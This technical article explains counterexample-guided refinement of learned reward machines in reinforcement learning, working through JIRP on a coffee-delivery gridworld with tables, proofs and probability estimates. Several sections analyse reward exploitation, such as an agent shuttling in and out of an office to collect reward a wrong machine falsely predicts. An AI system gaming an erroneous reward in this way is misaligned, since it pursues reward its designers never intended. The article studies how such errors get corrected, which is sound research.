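# Counterexample-guided refinement of learned reward machines: when it corrects an agent that exploits their errors

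## Reward machines and what it means to exploit one

A reward machine is a finite automaton that describes when a reinforcement learning agent earns reward. At each step of an episode, it reads any notable events, updates its state to track progress on the task, and outputs a reward. A programmer may write the machine, or the agent may have to infer it from the rewards it receives while it is still learning how to act. An inferred machine can be wrong, and an agent that trains on a wrong machine may learn to pursue reward that the environment does not give.

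Counterexample-guided refinement is a way to repair a learned reward machine. Whenever an episode contradicts the machine, the learner stores that episode and infers a new machine that agrees with every episode stored so far. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such algorithm, JIRP.

### Rewards that depend on the past

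A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error in an environment that researchers usually model as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s, a, s′) and gives the agent a reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and the goal is a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

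Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the latest transition (s, a, s′).

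Even a simple errand breaks the condition. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses an office gridworld, where the agent moves between cells in the four cardinal directions. One cell has a coffee machine and another is the office. The agent must fetch coffee and then reach the office, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. (The version here omits the original's decorations, which the agent must not step on, to keep the task small enough to work through by hand.) Entering the office gives a reward of 1 with coffee and 0 without, although the cell and the move are the same. The right action also depends on the past. Halfway between the two places, the agent should turn towards the coffee machine if it has no coffee and towards the office if it does.

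To handle such rewards, Xu and colleagues use a labelled Markov decision process, which extends an ordinary one with a finite set P of high-level events and a labelling function L. This function maps each transition (s, a, s′) to its label, the set of events that the agent detects on that transition. The reward function takes the whole trajectory so far as input, not just the last transition. A finished episode yields a trace (λ, ρ), where λ = ℓ₁…ℓₖ is the sequence of labels and ρ = r₁…rₖ is the sequence of rewards.

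Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give a short example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent starts one cell to the right of the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and goes down twice into the office. The event c means that the agent is at the coffee machine, and o means that it is at the office. The four moves produce the labels {c}, {}, {}, {o} and the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1. Steps with no event never matter in this task, so we can drop them and write the trace as (c o; 0 1).

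All this assumes, as Parac and colleagues spell out, that the label sequence preserves whatever in the history determines the reward. If the reward depended on whether the coffee was still hot and no event recorded the temperature, no automaton over c and o could predict the reward.

### The machine, formally and for the coffee task

In Xu and colleagues' definition a reward machine is a Mealy machine, meaning an automaton that produces an output on every transition. It consists of:

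- a finite set V of states, with an initial state v_I;
- a transition function δ: V × 2^P → V, which gives the next state for each state and label;
- an output function σ: V × 2^P → ℝ, which gives the reward for each state and label.

Here 2^P is the set of all possible labels. The machine A starts in v_I, reads a label sequence λ, and outputs a reward sequence A(λ). A encodes the environment's reward function if A(λ) equals the rewards received on every trajectory the environment allows.

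Two states are enough for the coffee task. The agent has no coffee in the initial state v₀ and has coffee in v₁. When the reward machine reads c in v₀, it outputs 0 and moves to v₁. When it reads o in v₀, it outputs 0 and stays in v₀, so an agent that reaches the office without coffee earns nothing and the episode continues. In v₁, it outputs 0 and stays in v₁ if the agent visits the coffee machine again, but if it reads o, it outputs 1 and the episode ends. Episodes without a delivery end at a fixed maximum length. δ(v₁, o) also needs a value, but any value will do because no label follows a delivery.

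The reward no longer depends on history if the agent treats the pair (s, v) as its state, where s is its cell and v is the machine's current state. A move from s to s′ takes the machine from v to δ(v, L(s, a, s′)) and gives a reward of σ(v, L(s, a, s′)). Entering the office gives a reward of 0 from (s, v₀) and 1 from (s, v₁), so the reward is Markovian over pairs and Q-learning works again, with estimates q(s, v, a). On the 12 × 9 grid that Parac and colleagues use, the 108 cells become at most 216 pairs.

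So the machine both predicts reward and serves as the agent's memory of what has happened. A single error in δ can make both the prediction and the memory wrong.

Not every reward function can be encoded by a reward machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine can distinguish histories only by a finite set of regular expressions, so it cannot, for instance, keep an unlimited count of visits to a state. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove that some finite machine encodes the reward when episodes have a maximum length and the reward takes finitely many values and depends only on the labels. Their construction uses a separate state for every time step of every possible trajectory, so the proof does not guarantee a small machine.

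### Why the machine may have to be learned

Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that since someone has to program the reward function, the programmer might as well show its structure to the agent. This is reasonable for simulators and hand-built tasks. In the JIRP paper, Xu and colleagues reply that the learner often has no access to the reward function, and that even a known one can be hard to write as an automaton. Their motivating example is a car that must drive from A to B, stopping for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and not at all on priority roads. After perhaps 100 time units, it receives 1 if it arrived and obeyed the rules and 0 otherwise, so the reward signal never includes the rules themselves.

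A learner in this position must pick a machine that agrees with a finite set of traces, and usually a great many do. For example, there are 4⁴ = 256 two-state machines over the labels c and o with rewards 0 and 1, because each of the four combinations of state and label has two possible next states and two possible outputs. If the learner has seen only the successful episode (c o; 0 1), 64 of the 256 agree with the data. A one-state machine that outputs 0 on c and 1 on o also agrees. A learner that picks the smallest consistent machine, as JIRP does, will choose this one, which is wrong because it rewards reaching the office without coffee.

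Adding an episode in which the agent visits the office before getting coffee, (o c o; 0 0 1), rules out the one-state machine and leaves only ten of the 256, including the true one. Another of the ten moves to v₁ on the first event of either kind, so it rewards two visits to the office even without coffee. It has two states, as the true machine does, so preferring smaller machines doesn't separate them. That requires an episode such as (o o; 0 0), in which the agent visits the office twice without coffee and gets no reward.

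Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Xu and colleagues note in the JIRP paper that several machines can encode the same reward function, because they may differ on label sequences that the environment does not permit. In a building where the only way to the office led across the coffee machine's cell, the one-state machine would give the correct rewards for every attainable label sequence, so relying on it would not mislead an agent.

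Machines that give the same rewards can also differ in how much they remember. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues show this in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, using a world where pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms and the agent sees only the room it is in. They draw three machines that all output 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise. The smallest predicts reward perfectly but is useless as memory, while the largest, with four states, tracks what the agent knows about where the cookie is. This difference matters when the agent cannot see the full state. In the coffee task the agent can see the full state, so it needs only a machine that gets every attainable reward right.

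### Overprediction, underprediction and exploitation

H, for hypothesis, is the learner's current machine, and A is a machine that reproduces the real rewards. A trace (λ, ρ) is a counterexample to H when H(λ) ≠ ρ. H can predict more reward than the trace records, or less.

H overpredicts when it outputs more reward than the environment gives, and underpredicts when it outputs less. The one-state machine above overpredicts on the trace (o; 0), where it outputs 1. A machine that always outputs 0, a natural first guess before any reward has arrived, underpredicts on (c o; 0 1).

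One trace can contain both errors. A machine that rewards picking up the coffee but not delivering it outputs 1 0 on the label sequence c o, where the environment gives 0 1. The trace is a counterexample even though the totals match, because rewards are compared step by step.

Overpredicted reward attracts an agent that trains on H's outputs, whereas underpredicted reward gives it no reason to go anywhere. With the one-state machine, the agent walks straight to the office, then repeatedly steps out and back in, collecting another predicted reward every second move. With γ = 0.9 and a long episode, this is worth about 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.3 from the first arrival onwards, while a real delivery is worth 1 and ends the episode. The agent therefore gets a higher return under H by shuttling than by doing the task, although the environment gives it no reward for shuttling.

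This is exploitation of the machine: behaviour that scores well under H and badly under the true reward. In symbols, let J_H(π) be the expected return of a policy π when H's outputs count as the reward, and J_A(π) the same with the true rewards. Then

J_H(π) − J_A(π) = E[ Σ γ^t (h_t − r_t) ],

where h_t is the reward that H outputs at step t, r_t is the reward that the environment pays, and the expectation runs over the episodes that π produces. An exploiting policy has a high J_H(π), a low J_A(π), and therefore a large positive gap. Nothing here requires the agent to know that H is wrong. It is maximising the reward it has.

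Much bad behaviour falls outside the definition. An agent with the correct machine may wander for thousands of steps because it has not yet found the coffee. Its return is low under both H and A, and it needs more training. An agent whose machine outputs 0 for everything also performs badly. Its machine is wrong, but every policy scores 0 under that machine, so the agent cannot exploit the error.

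A badly designed environment reward is a different problem from an error in H. Suppose the building's owner wants the decorations left intact, but the programmer sets a reward of 1 for any delivery. An agent that tramples the decorations while making a delivery is exploiting A itself. H can still agree with A on every trace, in which case there is no counterexample to find.

### Where the counterexample idea comes from

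Learning automata from counterexamples long predates reward machines. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown regular language by questioning a teacher. Her *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) describes the two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a hypothesis is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that the hypothesis classifies wrongly. L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states of the smallest correct automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oxford, explains why for one version of the algorithm. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, so the learner never needs more equivalence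 queries than the smallest correct automaton has states.

Angluin's counterexamples are either strings that the hypothesis wrongly includes, which resemble overpredictions of reward, or strings that it wrongly leaves out, which resemble underpredictions. Her paper also defines narrower queries that can each return only one of these kinds.

A reinforcement learning agent has no teacher to answer its queries. Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021) observe in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* that ordinary training largely answers equivalence queries, because it produces counterexamples. Membership queries are harder. To find out what the label sequence red, blue, red would earn, the agent has to act in an uncertain environment so that exactly those labels occur. The 2020 algorithm by Xu, Wu and colleagues trains a second set of q-values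 for this purpose. JIRP makes no queries and infers its machine from the traces it has stored.

Angluin also considered how to learn without reliable answers to equivalence queries. Her substitute tests the hypothesis on random examples and accepts it if a large enough sample contains no counterexample. The accepted hypothesis is probably approximately correct, but only with respect to the distribution the examples came from. In reinforcement learning, that distribution depends on the agent's current policy.

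The word "refinement" comes from program verification. A model checker tests whether every possible run of a program or circuit satisfies some property, but real designs have too many states to check directly. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000), which builds on earlier work by Robert Kurshan and others, describes a method that checks a simplified model with merged states. In a small example, a traffic light must always eventually turn red again. Merging green and yellow into a single state "go" produces a model that can stay in "go" forever, and the checker reports this as a violation. The counterexample is spurious because the real light cannot do this, so the method splits a merged state to remove it and checks again. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, the method found a subtle error after three such refinements.

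JIRP uses the same loop without the conditions that make it safe in verification. Clarke and colleagues' simplified model allows every behaviour of the real system, and possibly more, so for the properties they check, checking it can produce false alarms but cannot miss a violation. They can also test each counterexample against the full design. A hypothesis reward machine can err in both directions, and the learner can check it only against episodes the agent has run.

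## The refinement loop step by step

JIRP alternates between learning a policy with the current hypothesis machine H and repairing H. Xu and colleagues presented it at the planning conference ICAPS in 2020, a year after the preprint. The basic version repeats these steps:

1. The agent runs one episode, using H as its memory, and records the trace (λ, ρ).
2. The learner runs H on the label sequence λ and compares the outputs H(λ) with the received rewards ρ.
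3. If the two sequences are equal, H stays as it is and the next episode starts.
4. If they differ anywhere, the learner adds the trace to the sample X.
5. It then infers a new H, with as few states as possible, that agrees with every trace in X. It resets the q-functions and starts the next episode.

JIRP runs its episodes with QRM (Q-learning for reward machines), which Toro Icarte and colleagues designed for an agent that already has the right machine. QRM keeps a separate q-function q^v for each machine state v. When the agent is in cell s and H is in state v, the agent usually takes the action with the highest q^v(s, a), but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. After the move, QRM updates q^v. It also updates the q-function of every other machine state, using the reward that H would have output from that state, so one step into the office updates the agent's estimates for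 arriving both with and without coffee. In JIRP, the update for the current state uses the reward the environment actually gave, but the updates for the other states have to use H's outputs, so a false prediction can affect the policy.

The test in step 2 requires an exact match. JIRP never removes a trace from X, so every later machine is correct on the label sequences already in X.

### The first two counterexamples in the coffee task

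JIRP needs an initial machine, and Xu and colleagues leave the choice open. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, Neider (2023), one of JIRP's designers, starts with a single state that outputs 0 on every label. Nothing contradicts this machine until the agent receives its first reward. In the coffee task, that happens at the first delivery, which the agent has to reach by chance while exploring. The delivery produces the trace (c o; 0 1), but H outputs 0 0, so the trace becomes the first member of X.

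The new H is the one-state machine described earlier, which rewards any visit to the office.

The same thing happens in Neider's talk, where a robot earns 1 for visiting A, B, C and D in that order. After the first success, the inferred machine outputs 1 as soon as the robot reaches D. But the environment gives −1 to a robot that goes straight from A to D, so the machine's prediction is off by 2.

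In the coffee task, the shortest trace that exposes the error is (o; 0). The agent may well have produced this trace many times before its first delivery, but JIRP stores only counterexamples, and the all-zero machine predicted the reward correctly each time, so none of those traces were kept. The agent has to repeat the unrewarded visit before JIRP can correct the error. If JIRP stored every trace, it would never propose the one-state machine, but every inference would have to fit a much larger sample.

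### Searching for the smallest machine

X now contains (c o; 0 1) and (o; 0). A one-state machine would have to output both 0 and 1 on o, so JIRP needs a larger one.

Xu and colleagues propose searching with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some k-state machine agrees with X. It stops at the first k for which the solver finds satisfying values. Every smaller size has failed, so this machine is a minimal consistent machine.

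Neider spells out the variables. Under more readable names than his, they are:

- next(p, ℓ, q), which is true if the machine moves from state p to state q on label ℓ;
- out(p, ℓ, r), which is true if it outputs reward r in state p on label ℓ;
- at(λ, p), which is true if it is in state p after reading λ, where λ is any beginning of a stored label sequence.

Some constraints only ensure that the solution is a valid machine. For each state and label, exactly one "next" variable and exactly one "out" variable must be true. For each λ, exactly one "at" variable must be true, and the empty sequence must leave the machine in its initial state.

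Two more constraints connect the machine to the data. If at(λ, p) and next(p, ℓ, q) are true, then at(λℓ, q) must be true. If at(λ, p) is true and the sample contains reward r for label ℓ after λ, then out(p, ℓ, r) must be true.

For k = 1, the machine is in v₀ both at the start and after reading c. The trace (o; 0) therefore forces out(v₀, o, 0), and the trace (c o; 0 1) forces out(v₀, o, 1). These cannot both be true, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

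For k = 2, the formula has 24 variables, eight of each kind, and the solver can avoid the conflict by making at(c, v₁) true, which means the machine moves to a new state when it reads c. The formula is small because the traces are short. A single office episode of 1,000 steps can add 1,000 prefixes, each needing k more variables.

### Eight machines that fit

The two traces determine most of the two-state machine. It outputs 0 and moves to v₁ when it reads c in v₀. When it reads o, it outputs 0 in v₀ and 1 in v₁. The traces leave open where o leads from v₀, where c leads from v₁, and whether c outputs 0 or 1 in v₁, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 machines are consistent with them.

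(As before, the next state after o in v₁ doesn't matter. Either the episode is over, or H has just output a false reward and the trace is already a counterexample.)

The table lists all eight, with their outputs on two new label sequences. The true rewards are 0 0 1 for c c o and 0 0 for o o.

| Machine | o in v₀ leads to | c in v₁ leads to | c in v₁ outputs | Outputs on c c o | Outputs on o o | Errors |
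|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v₀ | v₁ | 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 | none |
| 2 | v₀ | v₁ | 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 0 | overpredicts |
| 3 | v₀ | v₀ | 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 | underpredicts |
| 4 | v₀ | v₀ | 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 | both |
| 5 | v₁ | v₁ | 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 | overpredicts |
| 6 | v₁ | v₁ | 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 | overpredicts |
| 7 | v₁ | v₀ | 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 | both |
| 8 | v₁ | v₀ | 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 | both |

Machine 1 is the true machine. Six of the others overpredict on at least one of the two sequences. Machine 3 never overpredicts, but it stops counting the coffee as collected if the agent visits the coffee machine a second time. The best policy under Machine 3 is to fetch coffee once and go to the office, which is also best under the true reward.

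All eight have two states, so the solver may return any of them. Suppose it returns machine 5, described earlier, which rewards a second office visit even without coffee. The trace (o o; 0 0) refutes machine 5, along with machines 6, 7 and 8. Suppose the solver then returns machine 2, which rewards every repeat visit to the coffee machine. Under this H, stepping on and off the coffee machine's cell is worth more than a delivery. The trace (c c o; 0 0 1) refutes machines 2, 3 and 4, leaving only machine 1, the true machine. On this run, JIRP stored four traces and inferred a machine four times. By chance, the solver could have returned machine 1 after the second trace.

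Real traces also contain eventless steps, which this example leaves out, and they make the search harder. In Parac and colleagues' example, the agent starts two moves above the office. A delivery gives the labels {c}, {}, {}, {o}, and walking straight to the office gives {}, {o}. Both traces are consistent with a two-state machine that ignores coffee and rewards reaching the office whenever the number of eventless steps so far is even. JIRP needs enough episodes to learn that eventless steps don't matter.

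### Merging states instead

Finding a minimal machine is hard in general, because deciding whether some machine with at most k states agrees with a given sample is NP-complete. Xu and colleagues derive this from a 1978 result by E. Mark Gold about regular languages. Checking a proposed machine is easy, since you can run it on the traces, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time. SAT solvers handle many moderately sized cases well, but Xu and colleagues found that the approach does not scale to large problems.

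They therefore offer a faster alternative called RPNI-RM, adapted from an older algorithm for learning regular languages. It starts from a machine that stores the sample as a tree, with one state for every prefix of a stored label sequence. It then tries to merge pairs of states, undoing any merge that makes the machine inconsistent with a stored trace. When no merges are left, it directs any missing transition to a sink state, where the output is fixed but arbitrary. The running time is polynomial in the number of symbols in the sample.

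On the sample (c o; 0 1) and (o; 0), the tree has four states, for the empty sequence, c, o and c o. Merging the first two fails because the merged state would need to output both 0 and 1 on o. If the algorithm next tries to merge the states for o and c o into the initial state, both merges succeed and two states remain. The sample doesn't determine what happens on a second c, so RPNI-RM sends that transition to the sink.

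If the sink's output is 0, the resulting machine has three states, one more than necessary, and it predicts no reward after a second coffee visit. The trace (c c o; 0 0 1) contradicts this. With that trace in the sample, the same merging order produces the true machine, and JIRP never needs a trace with two office visits without coffee. This is partly luck, because merging the state for o into the initial state relies on the assumption that an early office visit changes nothing, which happens to be true in this task.

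RPNI-RM can return a machine with more states than necessary. JIRP's convergence theorem relies on minimal machines, so it does not cover the version of JIRP that uses RPNI-RM. Xu and colleagues report that the policies usually still converge to optimal ones in practice.

Researchers are still working on faster inference. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares a new method with one based on integer programming and one based on hidden Markov models. The tests use grids of 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 cells and tasks of three to five phases.

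### Batches of counterexamples

In the basic loop, every counterexample triggers a new inference. Early in training, when H is nearly always wrong, the solver could run after almost every episode. Xu and colleagues therefore add an option to collect counterexamples in a separate set and move them into X only every N episodes, so the learner infers one new machine from all of them. If H is machine 7, for instance, both (c c o; 0 0 1) and (o o; 0 0) contradict it, and a batch that contains both leads directly to the true machine.

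Batching delays corrections, because between inferences the agent keeps training with a machine that the learner already has evidence against. The agent can go on exploiting an error until the batch closes. In the office experiments below, N is 30 and an episode has up to 1,000 steps, so the learner doesn't act on a mismatch in the first episode of a batch until 29 more episodes have run, which can take up to 29,000 steps. JIRP needed at most 150,000 steps to converge there, so a single delay can take up nearly a fifth of the training.

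### Keeping what the agent has learned

The basic loop also resets all q-functions after each inference. This erases what the agent learned about navigating the building, although only its model of the reward was wrong. Xu and colleagues avoid some of this loss by carrying q-functions over between equivalent states.

H[v] denotes the machine H started in state v. A state v of the old machine H and a state v̂ of the new machine Ĥ are equivalent if H[v](λ) = Ĥ[v̂](λ) for every label sequence λ. When the learner finds an equivalent pair, it copies v's q-function, q^v, to v̂. Any new state without an equivalent gets a fresh q-function.

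The optimal value of a state depends only on the rewards still to come. Equivalent states give the same reward on the next label and then move to states that are again equivalent. Xu and colleagues use this to prove, by induction on the number of remaining steps, that equivalent states of two machines that encode the true reward have the same optimal q-function.

Suppose the loop replaces machine 5 with machine 1, and both machines stay in v₁ after giving a reward. The two machines produce the same outputs on every label sequence when they start in v₁, so the agent keeps the q-function it learned there for taking coffee to the office. But their outputs differ on the sequence o o when they start in v₀, so the agent relearns the q-function for v₀ from scratch.

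The definition is strict because it covers every label sequence, including those the environment can never produce. If both machines returned to v₀ after a payoff, they would differ in what follows a delivery, so the v₁ states would not count as equivalent, even though no episode continues past the delivery.

The theorem assumes two correct machines, while JIRP applies the rule to hypotheses that may both be wrong. Machines 6 and 2 both reward repeat visits to the coffee machine, so if the learner moves from one to the other, it can carry over any inflated estimates for those visits. A refinement that removes the false reward changes the predictions of every state from which the machine could output it. Those states then have no equivalent in the new machine, so JIRP does not transfer their old estimates. Xu and colleagues prove that neither batching nor transfer affects the convergence guarantee.

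### The original experiments

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP in three simulated scenarios in 2019, with batching, q-transfer and RPNI-RM switched on. The theorem does not guarantee that this version converges. Each curve averages ten independent runs.

In the first scenario, a car with deterministic moves has to reach its destination while obeying the right-of-way rules described earlier. The second is the office gridworld, where a move sends the agent to each of two adjacent cells with probability 0.05. Its four tasks range from the coffee delivery to a longer errand in which the agent goes to the office, gets coffee, returns to the office and goes to the mail. In the third, modelled on Minecraft, the agent collects materials and uses tools in a set order to make a plank, a stick, a bow or a bridge.

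| Scenario | Episode length | N | JIRP reached optimal policies within | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 steps | 100 episodes | 100,000 steps | near-zero reward for up to 2,000,000 steps |
| Office, 9 × 12 cells | 1,000 steps | 30 episodes | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft, 21 × 21 cells | 400 steps | 30 episodes | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

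(The paper's introduction gives 60% for the Minecraft baselines as well.)

One baseline was ordinary Q-learning with extra memory, a list of bits that record which labels the agent has encountered. The other was a hierarchical method in which a controller chooses the next label to aim for and neural networks choose the moves.

The bits are enough for the coffee delivery, where the agent only has to know whether it has coffee, but not for the longer errand, because they have the same values before and after the second office visit. On such tasks the first baseline lacks the memory that the optimal policy needs, however long it trains. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an inferred machine provides useful memory, but weaker evidence that JIRP learns faster than a method with equally good memory.

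On their conference poster, Xu and colleagues claim that JIRP can improve sampling efficiency by at least 20 times. The car results are consistent with that claim, since the baselines had learned almost nothing after 20 times as many steps as JIRP needed.

In one typical car run, the final machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every attainable label sequence. No learner could do better from episodes alone. The results give little evidence about exploitation during training, because Xu and colleagues plot the agent's reward and draw the final machines but do not report how many counterexamples JIRP stored or how long the agent trained with a machine that overpredicted reward.

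### The loop without labels

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) still uses the same loop, but removes the need for a programmer to define events such as "coffee". The machines' transitions depend directly on the environment's state, through conditions such as 2 ≤ x < 3 on a coordinate. In the more ambitious of the paper's two versions, the user supplies only the general form of the condition, and the solver finds the numbers.

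The rest closely follows basic JIRP. The learner starts with a one-state machine and stores each trajectory whose rewards contradict it. It then searches for a machine consistent with the stored trajectories, trying one state, then two, and so on, and starts again with new q-tables.

Krug and Neider tested this on an office task in which the agent earns 1 for visiting one inner office, 2 for then visiting another, and 10 for then returning to its starting point. On a discrete grid, both versions performed optimally. When the user supplied the conditions, the learned machine had one state fewer than the true one, but it gave the correct rewards on every attainable trajectory because each episode ends with the reward of 10.

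The results were less exact when positions were continuous. With conditions that the solver had to complete, the learned machine placed the edges of the first inner office slightly wrong. It gave false rewards only in strips at most about 0.002 units wide, in a building 15 units long. No agent stepped into one of these strips at the right stage of the task during training. If one had, it would have produced a counterexample, and the learner would have moved the boundary.

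## Which errors the agent's own behaviour exposes

JIRP can correct an error in the learned machine H only after an episode contradicts H. Which episodes occur depends largely on the agent's policy, which in turn depends on H. If H overpredicts the reward on some route, the agent has a reason to take that route, and taking it produces the trace that refutes H. An underprediction gives the agent a reason to avoid the route, so the refuting trace appears only if exploration happens to produce it.

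### Why exploitation produces counterexamples

Let D = Σ γ^t (h_t − r_t) be the excess of predicted over real reward in one episode. The gap J_H(π) − J_A(π) is the average of D over the episodes that π produces. If π exploits H, this average is positive, so D must be positive in some episodes. In each of those, H outputs too much reward on at least one step, so the trace is a counterexample. If G is the largest value D can take, then

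P(counterexample) ≥ (J_H(π) − J_A(π)) / G.

A policy whose gap is half of G therefore produces a counterexample to H in at least half of its episodes. Slight exploitation can last longer, because a gap of 1% of G guarantees a counterexample in only 1% of episodes.

Underprediction has no such guarantee. Suppose the agent has learned π_H, the best policy under H, and π_H never produces a counterexample. Then J_H(π_H) = J_A(π_H). If some other policy π* does better under the true reward, we have

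J_A(π*) > J_A(π_H) = J_H(π_H) ≥ J_H(π*),

so H underpredicts the return of π*. In other words, once the agent's own behaviour has stopped contradicting H, the agent can only be missing out on reward that H underpredicts. H may still overpredict elsewhere, but only on routes that look no better than the current one even with the false reward included.

### How false reward reaches the policy

The argument so far assumes that the agent's reward is H's output. JIRP, though, updates the Q-function for H's current state with real rewards, and uses H's outputs only to update those for the other states.

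A one-state machine has no other states, so under JIRP the agent trains entirely on real rewards. The false reward for reaching the office without coffee never enters the q-function, so it can't reinforce the endless shuttling that would be optimal under this machine. The agent still refutes the machine the first time it happens to reach the office without coffee.

With two states, false reward can enter the estimates. Machine 5, for example, moves to the rewarding state v₁ on the first office visit, even without coffee. In this example, all estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, γ = 0.9, and the machine stays in v₁ after giving a reward. An agent without coffee starts in the corridor next to the office, enters, leaves and enters again. The environment gives a reward of 0 each time.

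| Move | Machine state before the move | Update from the real reward | Update from H's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter office | v₀ | v₀, entering: stays at 0 | v₁, entering: 0 → 0.1 |
| Leave office | v₁ | v₁, leaving: 0 → 0.009 | v₀, leaving: stays at 0 |
| Enter office | v₁ | v₁, entering: 0.1 → 0.091 | v₀, entering: 0 → 0.0008 |

On the first move, H correctly predicts 0, but QRM also updates the estimate for v₁, where H outputs 1 for entering the office. This update would be right for an agent carrying coffee. However, H has just moved to v₁ although the agent has no coffee, so the agent now uses an estimate meant for one that does.

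The second move spreads the value by bootstrapping, the part of the Q-learning update that adds the discounted estimate for the next state. Leaving the office now looks worthwhile because it leads back to the corridor, where entering looks worthwhile. In the corridor, the greedy action is to re-enter the office. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent takes it with probability 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925. H then predicts 1 but the environment gives a reward of 0, so the episode becomes a counterexample. The third move also carries a little false value back to v₀.

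If JIRP collects counterexamples in batches, the agent keeps training on machine 5 for a while. Each re-entry gives a real reward of 0 and pulls the estimate down, while each first entry of an episode pushes it up towards 1. Suppose a share p of the updates to this estimate comes from H's output, and the agent never makes a real delivery. A round trip takes two moves, so the estimate q settles on average where q = p + γ²q, or q = p / (1 − γ²). For p = 1 this is 5.3, the value of shuttling to an agent that trains only on H. With one first entry and nine re-entries per episode, p = 0.1 and q is about 0.53. The real rewards make the false incentive ten times smaller, but the estimate stays above the correct value of 0.

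Other learners take all their reward from the automaton. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2021) presents ISA, which learns automata with a special accepting state for success. In ISA's version of QRM, every q-function, including the current state's, receives a reward of 1 when the automaton enters the accepting state and 0 otherwise.

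ISA checks after every step whether the automaton and the task agree about success. If they disagree, it ends the episode before updating any q-function, learns a new automaton and, in the QRM version, resets all the estimates. The step on which the automaton wrongly enters its accepting state therefore never trains the policy. As in JIRP, false reward can reach the policy only through the extra updates for other states.

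Prob-IRM, the method that Parac and colleagues designed for unreliable event detectors, has no such safeguard. It trains a neural network policy on the machine's own reward, and it learns a new machine only when the average mismatch over many episodes is high enough. Until then, the policy trains on the full false reward. However, an episode ends as soon as the agent's belief that the machine has reached a final state is at least 0.5, which limits the damage because the agent cannot collect the same false success repeatedly within one episode.

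### Reward that the machine leaves out

Adding a second office to the building shows how an underprediction can survive. The manager's office is at the end of a side passage, and delivering coffee there gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. Delivering it to the ordinary office still gives a reward of 1. Both offices are three moves from the entrance to the passage, so to an agent standing there with coffee, the manager's office is worth five times as much.

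Suppose the agent has learned the ordinary delivery and has never taken coffee to the manager. No trace in the sample determines the reward for delivering to the manager, so the solver can assign any output, and it assigns 0.

The extra updates, which spread false reward under machine 5, now fail to spread real reward. If the agent visits the manager without coffee, the correct machine would also use that step to update v₁'s estimate with the reward of 5 that the visit earns with coffee. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would rise from 0 to 0.5. H outputs 0, so the estimate stays at 0. From then on, the agent carries its coffee past the passage to the ordinary office, and every resulting trace agrees with H.

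Other underpredictions barely slow the agent down. Machine 3 treats the coffee as gone after a second visit to the coffee machine. In the example from Parac and colleagues, the office is three moves from the coffee machine (right, down, down). Suppose the agent has picked up its coffee and then accidentally bumps into the wall beside the machine. This counts as another visit, so Machine 3 returns to v₀. The policy for v₀ is to get coffee, so the agent bumps into the wall once more and then makes its delivery, having lost two moves. The error remains because the machine correctly predicts 0 0 0 1 for the events c c c o.

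To expose the first error, the agent would have to go right, down and down straight after the second visit, each time against the policy for v₀. To discover the manager's office, it would have to go three steps up the passage, each time against the policy for v₁. The two errors are equally hard to find from those points, although one wastes an occasional move and the other loses the agent four fifths of the available reward.

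### How long an underprediction can stay hidden

With ε = 0.1, the agent picks a random action on one step in ten. If there are four actions, any particular non-greedy action has a probability of 0.1/4 = 0.025. Three particular non-greedy actions in a row have a probability of 0.025³, or about one in 64,000.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used the same ε and four actions in their office gridworld experiments, which ran for 10,000 episodes. The table shows how the chance of discovery in 10,000 episodes depends on the length of the detour.

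| Non-greedy moves needed | Expected frequency | Chance of at least one discovery in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one episode in 40 | nearly 100% |
| 2 | one in 1,600 | 99.8% |
| 3 | one in 64,000 | 14% |
| 4 | one in 2,560,000 | 0.4% |

Those experiments also divided the episodes among 50 grids. If only one grid had the side passage, the agent would spend about 200 episodes in that grid, and the chance of discovering the manager's reward would fall from 14% to 0.3%.

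An overprediction at the same distance is far easier to expose. If the false reward has already made the three moves greedy, the agent makes all three in a row with probability 0.925³, or 79%, which is about 50,000 times the probability for the side passage.

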